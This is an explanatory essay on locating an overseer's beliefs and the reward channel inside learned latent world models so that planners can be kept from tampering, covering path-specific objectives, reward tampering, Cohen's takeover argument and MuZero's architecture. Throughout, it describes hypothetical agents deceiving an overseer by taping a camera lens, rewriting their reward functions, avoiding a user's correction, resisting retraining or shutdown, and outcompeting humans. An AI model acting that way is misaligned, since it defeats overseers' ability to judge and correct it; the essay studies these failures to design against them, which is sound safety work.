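# Finding the overseer and the reward channel inside learned latent world models

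## Severing a causal path, and the graph it normally needs

In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase later rewards. Many such agents also learn a world model, which predicts the results of their actions, and use it to choose what to do. The procedure that makes this choice is called the planner. In MuZero, a system best known for playing board games, the planner searches a tree of imagined moves. In the Dreamer agents, it trains a policy (a rule that assigns actions to situations) on imagined trajectories. Both summarise the situation in a latent state, a vector of numbers whose components are unlabelled.

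The reward channel connects the state of the task to the reward number. It consists of sensors, the program that computes the reward and, often, the judgement of an overseer, meaning the person or system that decides whether the agent has done well. An agent can raise its reward by doing the task or by manipulating the channel, for example by deceiving the overseer or covering a sensor. A planner that considers only predicted reward has no reason to prefer doing the task.

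One family of proposals leaves the reward unchanged and changes how the planner scores its options. The planner still counts the benefit of doing the task but ignores any benefit that comes through the overseer's beliefs or a manipulated sensor. To separate these benefits, the designer needs a causal graph in which the belief or the sensor is a named node, and the proposals assume that this graph is available. A latent vector has no named nodes, so the problem is whether anyone can find the relevant variable in the vector, test that it is the right one, and have the planner sever the path there.

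### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows from causes to their effects, with no loops. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from Judea Pearl, whose theory of causality this literature builds on. A burglar or a small earthquake sets off an alarm, and the alarm leads the security company to call. A householder who hears the alarm has reason to suspect a burglar, but not if they set it off themselves with the test button, even though the company still calls. Pressing the button is an intervention, written do(X = x). An intervention replaces whatever normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged, so it affects only what is downstream of X.

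Interventions can also be nested, and path-cutting depends on this. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, illustrate this with a lecturer who may put a lecture online. The decision affects test results both directly and by changing attendance. Let $A_l$ be what attendance would be if the lecture were online. Then $T_{A_l}$ is what test performance would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance took its online value, so the decision affects test results only through attendance. This quantity need not be observed, because it can be computed from a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its parents in the graph and a random background factor. The computation first finds attendance with the lecture online, then finds test results with the lecture offline and attendance fixed at that value.

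A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with two special sorts of node, decisions and utilities, and it allows a precise answer to the question which variables an agent has reason to control. The first attempt at a definition was too generous. It counted any variable that the agent would gain from controlling if it somehow could, and as Carey and colleagues pointed out, a chess program would on this definition always have an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, settled on the instrumental control incentive. The agent has one over X if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some decision $d$,

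$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o],$$

where $U$ is total utility and $o$ is what the agent observes before it decides. In words: expected utility changes when the decision acts on X and on nothing else.

They also proved a criterion that can be checked from the graph alone. A diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If no such path exists, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities and payoffs, so a designer can remove the incentive by cutting every such path. The existence of a path shows only that some choice of probabilities and payoffs would produce an incentive, and the actual ones may not.

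### The path-specific objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned the criterion into a method. They split the state of the environment into a robust part, $S$, and a delicate part, $Z$. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to push to a bad value through deliberate action. A person's political opinions are one example, since it may be wrong even to write down which opinions a system should prefer. The physical implementation of the reward function is another, because a designer can specify a penalty for tampering with it, but the agent may no longer receive that penalty once it has altered the implementation.

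Leaving $Z$ out of the reward formula does not solve the problem, because $Z$ influences $S$ at the next step and $S$ influences the reward. Farquhar and colleagues instead delete arrows. For the purpose of scoring, they remove every arrow into $Z$ from the agent's action and from the robust state, from the present step onwards. No directed path then leads from the action to $Z$, so by the criterion no incentive over $Z$ remains. The arrows out of $Z$ stay where they are. The resulting score for a candidate action $a$, which they call the path-specific objective, is (up to a constant that is the same for all actions)

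$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon).$$

Here $\bar a$ is a default action, $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course the delicate state would have taken under that default, $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and $\varepsilon$ is all the background randomness. The computation takes two runs of a simulator. The first run starts with the default action and records $Z$ at each step. The second starts with the candidate action, uses the same random draws, and overwrites $Z$ at each step with the recorded value. The reward collected in the second run is the score, and averaging over the random draws gives its expected value.

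The idea predates this formulation. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) credits it to Chris Olah and gives a first formal statement of it, with the source code of the reward program as the channel to ignore. Other schemes cut the path in the world itself. Everitt and colleagues discussed one in 2019, the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that should have no reason to issue self-fulfilling prophecies. A coin toss decides whether people read the answer. If they do, the reward is zero regardless of the answer, and if nobody does, the system is rewarded for being right. It therefore gains nothing by using its answer to change the world. The drawback is that the system learns only from answers that nobody used. Cutting the path in the score avoids this, but requires a model good enough to simulate the hypothetical.

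### A robot, a room and a camera

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of $Z$. A robot stands in a dirty room. An overseer watches through a camera and believes what it shows, and the robot receives a reward of 1 if the overseer believes the room is clean. The robot can clean the room, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and carries a penalty of 0.3. It can instead tape a picture of a clean room over the lens, which always works and carries a penalty of 0.1, or it can wait, which carries no penalty.

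In the graph, one path runs from the action through the room, the camera picture and the overseer's belief to the reward. A second path runs from the action to the condition of the lens and joins the first at the picture. A separate arrow connects the costs to the reward. The table gives each action's expected score with no cut and with two different cuts, both using waiting as the default.

| Action | No cut | Belief held at its value under waiting | Lens held uncovered |
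|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Tape | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a cut, the robot tapes the lens. Taping falsifies the overseer's belief, so a natural first remedy is to declare that belief delicate. With waiting as the default action, each action is then scored as if the overseer believed the room was dirty. This removes the reward for taping, but it also removes the reward for cleaning, which depended on the same belief. The scores now differ only by each action's penalty, so the robot waits. Making cleaning the default doesn't fix this. Every action is then scored as if the overseer held the favourable belief with probability 0.9, which gives scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, with waiting still the highest.

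If the designer declares the condition of the lens delicate instead, the path from the room to the belief stays open. Cleaning keeps its full score of 0.6. Taping is scored as though the tape had never reached the lens, so the overseer sees a dirty room and the robot loses 0.1 without gaining anything. The robot therefore cleans. The world model still contains the fact that tape covers lenses, but the score is calculated without it.

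Both cuts remove the incentive to deceive and satisfy the graphical criterion, but only the second leaves a useful robot. A designer cannot use the criterion to choose between them, because it tests only whether an incentive over the chosen variable remains, not how much legitimate reward the cut also removes.

### Where the default value comes from

In the example, the lens starts uncovered and stays uncovered unless the robot interferes. Realistic delicate variables change on their own, so the designer has to specify how they would have changed without the agent's interference. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

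A policy baseline is the most principled of the three. The designer simulates how $Z$ would evolve if the agent followed a policy they trust, and uses that trajectory. This requires a simulator for the whole system. A state baseline instead applies a rule for how $Z$ usually develops from its current value, which is enough if the designer knows the variable's natural behaviour. The crudest method, the fixed state, freezes $Z$ at its present value and suits variables that hardly change. Suppose a technician will cover the camera at noon for maintenance, whatever the robot does. A fixed state scores afternoon plans as if the lens were open, while a policy baseline accounts for the interruption, as does a state baseline whose rule includes the maintenance schedule.

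Whichever method the designer picks, the imputed value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation, or the incentive to tamper returns. If the value follows what the agent's own actions would bring about, the formula reduces to the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. The default action must also not involve tampering. If the robot's default were to tape the lens, the scoring would assume a covered lens throughout, the overseer would see a clean room in every case, and the scores for cleaning, taping and waiting would be 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The robot would wait, because waiting gets the same false picture without the effort of cleaning or taping.

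Taylor's version handles the default differently: it takes it from the agent's own behaviour. Let $d$ be a probability distribution over actions. Draw one action $A$ from $d$ and let it determine the channel variable $B$. Draw a second action $A'$ from a candidate distribution $d'$, and let $A'$ together with the $B$ already drawn determine the outcome $C$:

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\,[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

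The distribution $d$ is optimal if no $d'$ scores better against it. An optimal $d$ always exists, by the same kind of fixed-point argument that guarantees equilibria in games. For the robot, with the lens as $B$, the rule gives a sensible answer without any outside default. Taping always scores 0.1 less than waiting, so an optimal robot never tapes. The lens is then always uncovered, and cleaning scores highest.

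It does not always turn out so well. In Taylor's example, an agent can shut down at once, press its shutdown button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (which leads to the button being pressed), or destroy the button and make nine. If the button stays unpressed, utility is the number of paperclips. If it is pressed, utility is 10 if the agent shut down at once, 5 if it pressed the button itself, and 0 if it made paperclips. No single action is optimal under the rule, and the only solution is to choose between immediate shutdown and making ten paperclips with equal probability. The agent then has no reason to destroy the button, as intended. But although the rule gives this mixture a score of 5, its actual utility is always 0, because the button goes unpressed when the agent shuts down and is pressed when it makes paperclips.

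A comment under the post pointed out another oddity. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the button will be pressed, and the agent sees the result before it acts. Taylor's rule samples the button press independently of the coin, so the agent ignores information that would let it predict the press, even though it did nothing to influence the coin. The 2022 formula uses the same background randomness in both runs and conditions on the current state, so the agent can still use the coin to predict the press.

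### Removing an incentive leaves side effects in place

Farquhar and colleagues tested this responsiveness in a toy world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into the river. The person's position is the delicate variable. An ordinary agent barges and collects 10. The path-specific objective freezes the person's position at its present value, so an agent with that objective takes the long way and collects 1. This agent still responds to where the person is. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short way, because the position is now frozen at "in the river". The researchers checked this by making a tenth of the agent's moves random, so that it sometimes barged by accident. It then took the short way, as they intended.

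But the cut does not protect the variable. An agent with no incentive to change $Z$ may still change it, even systematically, as a side effect of something else. The robot that no longer gains from covering the lens may still knock the camera off its shelf while cleaning. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require stability, meaning that the delicate variable must withstand actions that are not aimed at it. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. One example can prove that a system is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem, and they treat it as an empirical question of degree. They suggest that isolated reward hardware may be stable.

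The second experiment tests a case where the condition fails. It uses an existing simulation of a recommender system in which users click on articles, return more often when the recommendations suit them, and grow more interested in whatever they have seen. User preferences were the delicate variable and user loyalty was not. All three kinds of baseline slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. They caused little loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Even a recommender that picked articles at random shifted preferences somewhat, and an accurate one shifted them faster because it repeatedly showed people the same topics.

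*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) raises a deeper objection. In its example, a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent in order to sell weapons. If the opponent wins with a flashy, expensive mace, the player comes to overrate maces and buys one. The designer declares the player's ranking of weapons delicate and scores each match as if the ranking had stayed the same. But the lost match also teaches the player how to handle a mace, so the inflated ranking and the new skill always occur together in the data. A model can therefore predict the purchase from either one and fit the data equally well. If it has learned to use the skill, holding the ranking fixed doesn't change its predictions, and the system goes on selling maces as it would have without the cut.

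A player with mace skills and an unchanged ranking would separate the two, but that case hardly ever occurs. A flexible model would still give an answer for such a player, but Armstrong and Gorman expect it to be unreliable, because anyone who fits the description is likely to be unusual, such as an artist who ignores a weapon's power and buys the mace for its looks. The researchers they criticised agreed, in a comment, that the lack of a control incentive does not make a variable safe from influence. Armstrong and Gorman replied that the danger is greater than side effects, because the agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

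One proposed fix is to add the skill to the list of delicate variables, and then add whatever else turns out to be correlated with it. A commenter who worked through this fix noted that each addition makes the agent less able to pursue its objective. The robot whose overseer's belief was held fixed is the extreme case of this problem.

For agents with learned world models, this objection matters more than the problem of side effects because it concerns the model rather than the environment. Suppose that in training the tape went over the lens only when the robot was standing next to the camera. A world model could then predict the overseer's belief from the robot's position as accurately as a model that represents the lens. A cut at the lens would not change that prediction, so taping would still score 0.9.

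### The graph has to come from somewhere

Farquhar and colleagues want to optimise path-specific effects, but they point out that real-world experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step. The calculation uses two values of the robust state after the first step, one under the candidate action and one under the default, and no real episode contains both. A simulator can easily combine the two runs, provided its mechanisms are correct. An agent that plans with a world model already has a simulator of sorts, which is a good reason to try severing the path there.

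But a simulator does not by itself provide a causal graph. Farquhar and colleagues list among their method's limitations that someone must define the graph and its vertices, and that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables. Someone must also observe at least part of the delicate state, which is hard when that state is psychological, such as a belief. If part of the state is hidden from the agent, the agent cannot compute the score by itself, but a designer who knows the hidden part can. Taylor had remarked in 2016 that the channel would be difficult to define precisely in any practical application.

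Everitt and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful in 2021 because many causal relationships follow directly from how a designer builds the agent and its objective. This is true of the parts a designer builds, since an engineer knows which program computes the reward and which wire carries it. But the design doesn't supply nodes for the overseer's belief about the room or for the condition of a lens that the agent knows only through pixels. Both were nodes in the robot example only because the example stipulated them. A planner that works in a learned vector can overwrite any coordinate it is told to, but no label shows which coordinates represent the lens, or whether the vector represents the lens separately from the room.

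## Which variable has to be cut: the reward channel and its parts

The parts that engineers built are the easiest to locate. They include the reward program and the reward head, which is the network output that predicts the next reward from the latent state. The reward head has a fixed place in the agent's architecture.

Locating the reward head is of little use by itself. The head learns from the rewards the agent has received, so its prediction combines the effects of the whole channel. If taping the lens brought a reward in training, an accurate reward head predicts a reward for taping it again. That single number doesn't show how much of the predicted reward is due to the tape, so the designer has to examine what produces the prediction.

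*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can corrupt the reward channel. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, the program's output, or the feedback from which the program learns. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program unchanged but causes it to receive false information about the task. For example, a self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination, and stop driving.

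### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds about. The task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. The reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond},t}\, D_t + \theta_{\text{rock},t}\, K_t,$$

where $D_t$ and $K_t$ are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area. The two parameters, each either +1 or −1, make up the implemented reward function. They start with the wrong values, so the program pays for rocks and deducts for diamonds. If the agent passes the tile where the user stands, the user corrects them. Each parameter also has a tile of its own, and the agent flips the parameter's sign by stepping on it.

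| In the goal area | Initial program | After the user's correction | After tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation. An agent choosing at time $k$ predicts the future states $S_t$ as before, but evaluates all of them with the parameters $\Theta_k$ that are in force now:

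$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Stepping on a parameter tile changes only later values of $\Theta$, and these no longer appear in the sum.

This remedy needs no search of the latent state. In its simplest version, the procedure takes the current state, the current reward parameters and a model that predicts future states, and it does not predict future parameters. The designer copies the reward program and runs the copy on every predicted future. The world model only has to predict something that the program can read. For example, a program that counts diamonds in a camera picture needs predicted pictures, because it cannot count diamonds in a vector of unlabelled numbers.

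In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen, a critic of the approach, still calls reward-function tampering a phantom problem for agents that plan with a model. An agent that already has its reward function does not need to learn a model of it, and without that model it cannot predict that its actions might change the function.

However, the agent will choose its later actions using whatever reward function it has then. An agent that anticipates this has a reason to keep its present function, since a different one would lead it to pursue something else. In the grid, it walks around the user, keeps the faulty parameters and gathers rocks. An agent that instead plans as though all its later actions will serve its present function has no reason to avoid the user or visit the parameter tiles. The user's tile lies on its direct path, so the user corrects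 the parameters and the agent gathers diamonds as intended.

Everitt and colleagues call these agents TI-considering and TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time inconsistency. A designer who mainly fears accidental damage to the reward function may want a TI-considering agent, while one who wants to be able to correct the function needs a TI-ignoring agent. The choice of training algorithm may unintentionally determine which kind results. Some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions the agent actually takes, seem to produce agents that anticipate the change, while Q-learning, which learns the value of the best available actions, seems to produce agents that ignore it.

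### The reward function must be private and state-based

The claim that the TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to tamper relies on two assumptions. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must also be state-based, meaning that the reward at a given moment depends on the state at that moment and not on the reward parameters in force.

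Privacy fails when someone else can read the program and reacts to it. An agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. A more ordinary case is an overseer who inspects the program every night and switches off any robot whose program has changed. The program's contents now affect what happens to the robot, so an accurate world model has to represent them. The planner can then have a reason to manipulate them, even though it scores every future with today's copy. The designer again has to search for a variable in the latent state. Farquhar and colleagues point out that work on reward tampering often assumes there is no influence of this kind.

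The other assumption fails if today's program awards points for, say, a high reading on the reward counter. Tampering would raise the reading later, and today's program would award points for that, so keeping a copy of the program would not protect against tampering.

A TI-considering agent requires the further assumption that the reward parameters carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might alter its reward function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues concede that in many settings these assumptions will hold only partly, and suggest that designers check them case by case.

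### False inputs pass through an honest program

In a variant of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward program counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles add fake diamonds or fake rocks to the view. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then visiting the goal area.

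Current-reward-function optimisation does not prevent this. The agent predicts a view full of diamonds, and the current reward program, intact and working as written, counts them and gives the plan a high score. Similarly, a robot that scores its plans by running a picture classifier on predicted camera images would still tape the lens.

In the formal model, a variable $\Theta^O$ describes how the observation depends on the features that matter for the task, and input tampering means pushing that variable outside its intended range. The range has to allow some variation, because this dependence also changes when the agent merely turns its head. $\Theta^O$ is awkward to look for because it can't be defined until the task is specified. The camera always shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the complete state of the world never changes. A picture held up to the lens changes only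 the camera's relation to the diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues define the relation, somewhat loosely, by how intervening on a task-relevant feature one step earlier affects the input of the reward function. For example, cleaning the floor changes the camera's picture unless there is tape on the lens. For a learned world model, this suggests that the thing to cut may be the strength of a dependence between two predicted quantities, rather than a coordinate of the latent state. The designer can run the reward program on any input, but can't inspect the relation between the world and the camera in the same way, because they would have to supply whole states of the world.

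An agent has less incentive to cover the reward program's camera if it uses the same camera, because it would also block its own view. If the reward program has a separate camera, the agent can cover it and still see.

In theory, the problem can also be solved without a latent variable. A reward function defined over the whole history of actions and observations can reward only one particular successful course of action. In the grid, it would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and stops. Such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, but a designer who knows that policy could program it directly and would have little use for a learning agent.

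### Reward computed from the agent's own beliefs

A more practical idea is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the task rather than on what its sensors currently show. Hibbard proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), in response to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's delusion box, a thought experiment in which an agent can rewrite its own observations. Ring and Orseau argued that a reinforcement learner will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists, because using it gives the maximum reward at every step.

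Hibbard observed that people do not usually behave this way. While he writes, his dogs are out of sight, and he believes that they are resting in the kitchen. He judges how happy they are from his mental model, which his observations inform but do not replace. Watching a film fills his eyes with things that are not happening, yet it leaves his model of the real world alone because he knows the film is make-believe. An agent built on the same lines first infers a model $q$ of its environment and then computes utility from the model's internal states:

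$$u(h)=\sum_{z} P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Here $h$ is the history of actions and observations, and $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states. The agent averages over the possible $z$, given $h$. Because $h$ includes the agent's own actions, an image of a clean room is weak evidence that the room is clean if the agent remembers taping that image to the camera lens.

Defining $u_q$ is difficult because the designer has to do it before the agent has learned $q$. Hibbard proposed specifications that the agent would later match to structures in its model. A specification for a person might consist of a name, an address, a description and some photographs. If nothing in the learned model matches, the agent fails or keeps exploring until something does. He supported the approach with two worked examples but said he had no proof for a broad class of agents.

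Everitt and colleagues extended the idea to agents with learned latent states. They write the reward as $R(B_t;\Theta^R)$, where the belief state $B_t$ summarises the history for prediction. It can be an explicit probability distribution or the internal state of a recurrent network, for which they cite MuZero. In the room example, a reward that depended on whether the latent state represented a clean room would give cleaning 0.6, taping −0.1 and waiting 0. The cut at the lens produced the same scores, but here the designer doesn't have to choose a default action.

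But the reward function must still infer correctly from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. If it misreads some belief states, the agent can collect reward by getting into those states, much as it could by fooling the camera. The designer therefore still has to search the same unlabelled vector, now for the state of the floor instead of the state of the lens. That may well be an improvement, since the state of the floor shows up in many more observations.

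The belief state must also contain the real diamonds' locations. Tracking them improves a model's predictions of observations only if some possible future observation would reveal them. The grid meets this condition because the fakes disappear when the agent tries to add a fifth, which clears its view, and tracking the real diamonds helps predict what it will then see. If tampering were permanent and complete, the model could discard their locations without ever making a wrong prediction.

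Further training causes another problem because it can change how a model represents the same belief. Suppose a model represents 90 per cent confidence that a room is clean as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterwards. A reward function that reads the first number now encourages the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the room has changed. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the environment model is a function of the entire history of interaction, so any utility defined on that model has to follow it as it changes. An agent that anticipates such a shift may have a reason to resist further training of its world model. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason, provided that its reward function stays fixed and its world model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

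This remedy can use a learned world model, as the proposal's reference to a recurrent network shows. Cohen reads the proposal as requiring designers to write a perfect world model by hand, so he considers it unworkable outside known environments. It instead requires a correct interpretation of the learned model, but nobody can write that interpretation in advance for an unlabelled vector either.

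Some designers already let a probe, a small predictor trained to read a named quantity from a network's internal states, set part of a reward, though for text rather than planning. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a probe to predict the reward for each correction that a system makes, and clips the probe's output to between 0.1 and 0.95 to reduce noise. Separate checks give no reward for a correction without substance and −0.2 for an illegible one. These precautions suggest that the designers are willing to rely on the probe alone only to a limited extent.

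### When the reward comes from an overseer's judgement

The room example has no reward program to copy, because the reward depends on what a person believes at the time. The designer can instead record many of the overseer's judgements, train a program to reproduce them, and freeze today's version to score predicted futures. The overseer's later opinions then don't affect the score, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. However, the agent can still gain by feeding the program misleading inputs, and any deception already present in the recorded judgements is built into the program.

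Freezing the program also means that the agent cannot plan for corrections it has yet to receive. If the agent keeps learning while it acts, the human's feedback becomes another thing to optimise. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2020) explains that such an agent can manipulate what it learns by manipulating the human. Everitt and colleagues compare two designs that avoid this.

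Under direct learning, the agent treats feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward function that it cannot influence. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. The designer has to specify how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible intention. This can't be learned from data, because nobody observes the intended reward. Designers often assume that the user acts more or less rationally, but that assumption doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with.

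The other design uses the feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed a safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent predicts that the user would have switched the program to diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. This design requires the world model to represent the overseer's judgement as a separate mechanism that works the same way in the real and hypothetical courses of events. This is the most demanding case so far for a learned latent model, because the designer has to find the process that produces the judgement and then run it under different circumstances.

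Both designs still give the agent an incentive to gather information, which is usually welcome but could extend to interrogating the user by force. A direct learner also ignores a real correction if it wrongly judges it uninformative, and the counterfactual agent ignores one that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

All this assumes that someone can tell which part of a predicted reward belongs to the task and which to the channel, but the rewards from training may not be enough to separate them. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne built their paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) on this ambiguity. Suppose the robot has cleaned hundreds of rooms, sometimes unsuccessfully, and nobody has ever covered the lens. One hypothesis is that reward depends on whether the room is clean. Another is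 that it depends on the number the channel delivers, whatever produced that number. Every episode with an uncovered lens is equally probable under both hypotheses, so more such episodes would not change their relative odds.

Cohen sets out six assumptions that lead from this ambiguity to disaster:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
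2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the channel hypothesis.
4. Experiments that would separate the hypotheses are possible, and cheap according to both.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

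The first four explain why an agent would test the channel and come to prefer tampering. The other two concern whether the agent would succeed against human resistance. The conclusion, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, is that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. One reader of Cohen's essay replied that he could follow the argument as far as interference with the reward, but not from there to catastrophe. The problem of locating a variable depends only on the part of the argument he could follow.

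The robot shows how little belief in the channel hypothesis it takes. Suppose the room gets dirty again every round, the tape lasts for one round, and the robot gives the channel hypothesis a probability $p$. Cleaning earns 0.6 a round under either hypothesis. Taping once earns $p - 0.1$ on average, so compared with cleaning it costs $0.7 - p$. If the tape works, the robot can tape in each of the remaining $N-1$ rounds and gain an extra 0.3 each time. The experiment is worthwhile when

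$$0.3\,p\,(N-1) > 0.7 - p.$$

At $p = 0.05$ this takes 45 rounds, and at $p = 0.01$ it takes 232. A robot that plans only one round ahead leaves the lens alone unless $p$ exceeds 0.7. Cohen therefore lists short planning horizons as one way to avoid the fourth assumption. Agents that have stopped learning cannot run the experiment.

Cohen also allows that the third assumption can fail. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably favour the hypothesis that the world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning, because the alternative, with a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result, takes far more to specify. This covers MuZero at chess, but it is less reassuring about an agent that works in the physical world, whose model has to include rooms, cameras and computers anyway. Cohen estimated a 25 per cent chance that the assumption fails for at least 35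 per cent of very advanced agents, and a 3 per cent chance that it fails for at least 90 per cent of them. He describes these figures as biased towards optimism.

The main published objection is that agents trained with reward need not be trying to obtain it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a reward, so an agent rewarded for cleaning might simply want clean rooms. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and then do it, and it could apply that habit elsewhere. But an agent can entertain the channel hypothesis without acting on it. Another of Cohen's readers gave the example of a monk who correctly believes that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but declines them because they would change what he pursues.

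The objection has less force for the agents considered here than it has in general, because a planner that ranks actions by predicted reward pursues predicted reward by construction. It is still unclear what the reward head predicts for a covered lens when its training data included none. The head is a single fitted function, not a list of weighted hypotheses, so its prediction depends on how the network happens to generalise.

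The critics pointed to humans, who mostly do not live to maximise the reward signals in their brains. They argued that the genome could not have encoded our goals directly, because that would require locating a learned concept such as death inside the brain, just as an engineer would have to locate the concept of a tree inside a trained network. Cohen replied that genes evidently do something similar, since people feel sexual attraction before they have any experience that could have rewarded it, but he admitted that he could not say how. If he is right, evolution has solved a version of Hibbard's matching problem. But a commenter noted that the critics had already assumed innate reward circuits, which could produce some instincts without any need to locate a learned concept in the brain.

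Separating the two hypotheses requires an episode in which the delivered reward doesn't match the state of the room. For example, if someone tapes over the camera lens in a dirty room, the task hypothesis predicts a reward of 0 and the channel hypothesis predicts 1. But the agent learns from the reward that the channel delivers, so any such episode will support the channel hypothesis. Designers could catch the episode and enter a 0 by hand, but their correction would then be part of the channel, and both hypotheses would again predict the same reward.

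Such episodes are more useful to the designer than to the agent. With a separate record of whether the room was clean, the designer can check what the reward head predicts when the lens is covered, and can train a probe to predict from the latent state whether the room is actually clean. Cohen describes a simpler check that requires no search. If the designers never give a reward above 0.9, a model that predicts a long run of 1s is predicting that something will successfully interfere with the channel. He gives the example to show the check's limits, because an agent that learns to avoid triggering it will take as much reward as it can without doing so.

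Neither check works if tampering makes no observable difference. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* notes that if rewards depend on which of several states the agent is in, and those states have identical observable consequences, no experiment could reveal which reward applied. It proposes defining rewards only over states that differ in what the agent could eventually observe. A dirty room behind a taped lens differs in this way from a clean one if the tape can peel off, if there is a second camera, or if the overseer sometimes walks in.

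## What MuZero and Dreamer keep in their latent states

A second camera or an unannounced visit makes a taped lens detectable in principle. Whether the agent's world model represents the tape depends on which prediction errors its training penalises. MuZero's training penalises errors in predicting rewards, returns and moves. Dreamer's training also penalises errors in predicting observations, so its latent state has to hold much more, although not necessarily the variable a designer wants to cut.

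### Three functions and three losses in MuZero

MuZero is the successor to AlphaZero, a program that looks ahead in chess, shogi and Go using rules that its designers supplied. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, did without the rules. MuZero learns three functions, all of them neural networks:

$$s^0=\mathrm{rep}(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=\mathrm{dyn}(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (p^k,v^k)=\mathrm{pred}(s^k).$$

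The representation function converts the observations so far, such as board positions or video-game frames, into a latent state $s^0$. The dynamics function takes a latent state and a hypothetical action and returns the immediate reward and the next latent state. The prediction function takes a latent state and returns a policy $p$, which gives each action a probability, and a value $v$, which estimates the return from that point on. The reward head is therefore part of the dynamics function, and the value head is part of the prediction function.

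To choose an action, MuZero encodes the present situation once and then builds a search tree. Each simulation starts at $s^0$ and moves down the tree, favouring actions with high estimated value, high probability under the policy and few previous visits. When the simulation reaches a new latent state, the prediction function evaluates it, and the search passes the result back up the tree. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It receives no new observations during the search, so it compares plans using only latent states that the dynamics function has produced.

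For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first moment, and applies the dynamics function for $K=5$ steps using the actions that the agent actually took. The loss is

$$\ell_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^{v}(G_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

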